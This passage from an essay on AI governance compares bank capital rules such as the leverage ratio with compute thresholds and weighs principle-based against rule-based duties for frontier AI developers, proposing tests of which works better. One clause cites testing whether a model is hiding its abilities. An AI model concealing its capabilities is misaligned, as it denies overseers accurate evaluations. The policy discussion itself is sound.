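Fast change makes a fixed number obsolete, as it has with compute thresholds. The leverage ratio has this problem less because it is a share of the bank's own assets, so 3% means much the same after a bank doubles in size. Its good record in banking is therefore a poor guide to how long a compute threshold will last.

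Detailed models also become less reliable when conditions change, because old data stop being relevant. In the banking simulation, 20 years of data made the models reliable, but Aikman and colleagues warn that a long record can be misleading after a structural break. AI developers don't have 20 years of relevant data, and what they learn about one generation of models may not apply to the next. Fast change is therefore a good reason to revise simple rules often, but little reason to adopt complicated ones.

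#### Strategic actors

In many of Haldane and Madouros's examples from outside finance, nobody wants the rule to fail. Publishing a list of warning signs doesn't change how avalanches behave, and a tennis player gains nothing from proving a forecast wrong. Banks and AI developers do gain from getting around a rule, so these examples are little evidence of how long a simple rule would keep working once it became law.

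The evidence from American banks is better, and it suggests that adaptation can make a simple measure less informative. A compute threshold could also become less informative if developers moved their effort to methods that don't count as training. A second measure, such as the capability score in the earlier sketch of default tiers, limits this loss of information.

### Rules and principles

There is a similar argument in AI governance about how specific legal duties should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with a rule that requires developers to test for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. Rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt more easily and suit cases where the regulator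 doesn't yet know which behavior would reduce the risk.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, with close oversight by regulators and third parties, while governments urgently build expertise. They think the law should probably become more rule-based over time. They treat the choice between principles and rules as a matter of degree and accept that some duties could be rules from the start.

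This disagrees with Haldane and Madouros less than it appears to, because a short rulebook leaves more to judgment. Both arguments start from how little anyone understands the risks. Haldane and Madouros want fewer but more experienced supervisors who rely less on detailed rules. They criticize long rulebooks for much the same reason that Schuett and colleagues criticize rigid ones, which is that people focus on the small print and miss the larger danger.

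The main difference is what happens when that judgment is wrong. Under a leverage ratio, a bank must hold a minimum amount of capital whatever its supervisor thinks of it, whereas under a principle, a developer has to do only what it, and eventually the regulator, considers adequate. Although "systems should be safe" is a short principle, applying it requires a full assessment of the risk, usually by the developer. In this respect, a principle is closer to an internal model than to a leverage ratio.

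Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind their advice and say that a more rule-based approach might be better if these are wrong. They assume, among other things, that developers are best placed to improve safety practices and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They also assume that developers' interests differ from the public's and that regulators have little expertise or information. The last two assumptions make principles risky, because the proposal depends on close oversight by regulators who lack expertise.

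The case for principles is strongest for duties that nobody yet knows how to specify, such as testing whether a model is hiding its abilities. It is weaker for duties that are already clear, such as reporting incidents by a deadline or meeting a minimum level of security against theft. These can be rules now, and they would still apply if the overseers were overworked or mistaken.

### What evidence would favor each side

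In 2009 the UK's bank regulator, the Financial Services Authority, asked banks how much capital they would hold against the same hypothetical portfolio, and Haldane and Madouros suggested repeating this exercise internationally. An AI regulator could similarly give several developers the same test results for an invented model and ask which safeguards they would apply. If their answers were similar and sensible, principles would be working. If one developer would restrict the model to vetted users and another would release it without filters, the regulator would have a strong reason to write a rule.

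Incident reports would allow a more direct comparison. Before each year, a regulator could record which AI models a simple indicator and a detailed risk model each rate as most dangerous, then check which list better predicted the serious incidents. The experiment with American banks suggests that the detailed model might need data from well over 50 incidents before it outperformed the simple indicator, and the regulator should probably favor the simple indicator until then. Catastrophes are too rare for such a test, so the regulator would still have to assume that whatever predicts smaller incidents also predicts the largest ones.

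The regulator should also watch whether the simple indicator becomes less accurate once the law relies on it. If compute or a capability score predicted incidents well among models that no law covered, but poorly among those near a legal threshold, developers would probably be adapting to the rule. The regulator would then need to replace the indicator or add a second one, much as bank rules now use a leverage ratio alongside risk weights.
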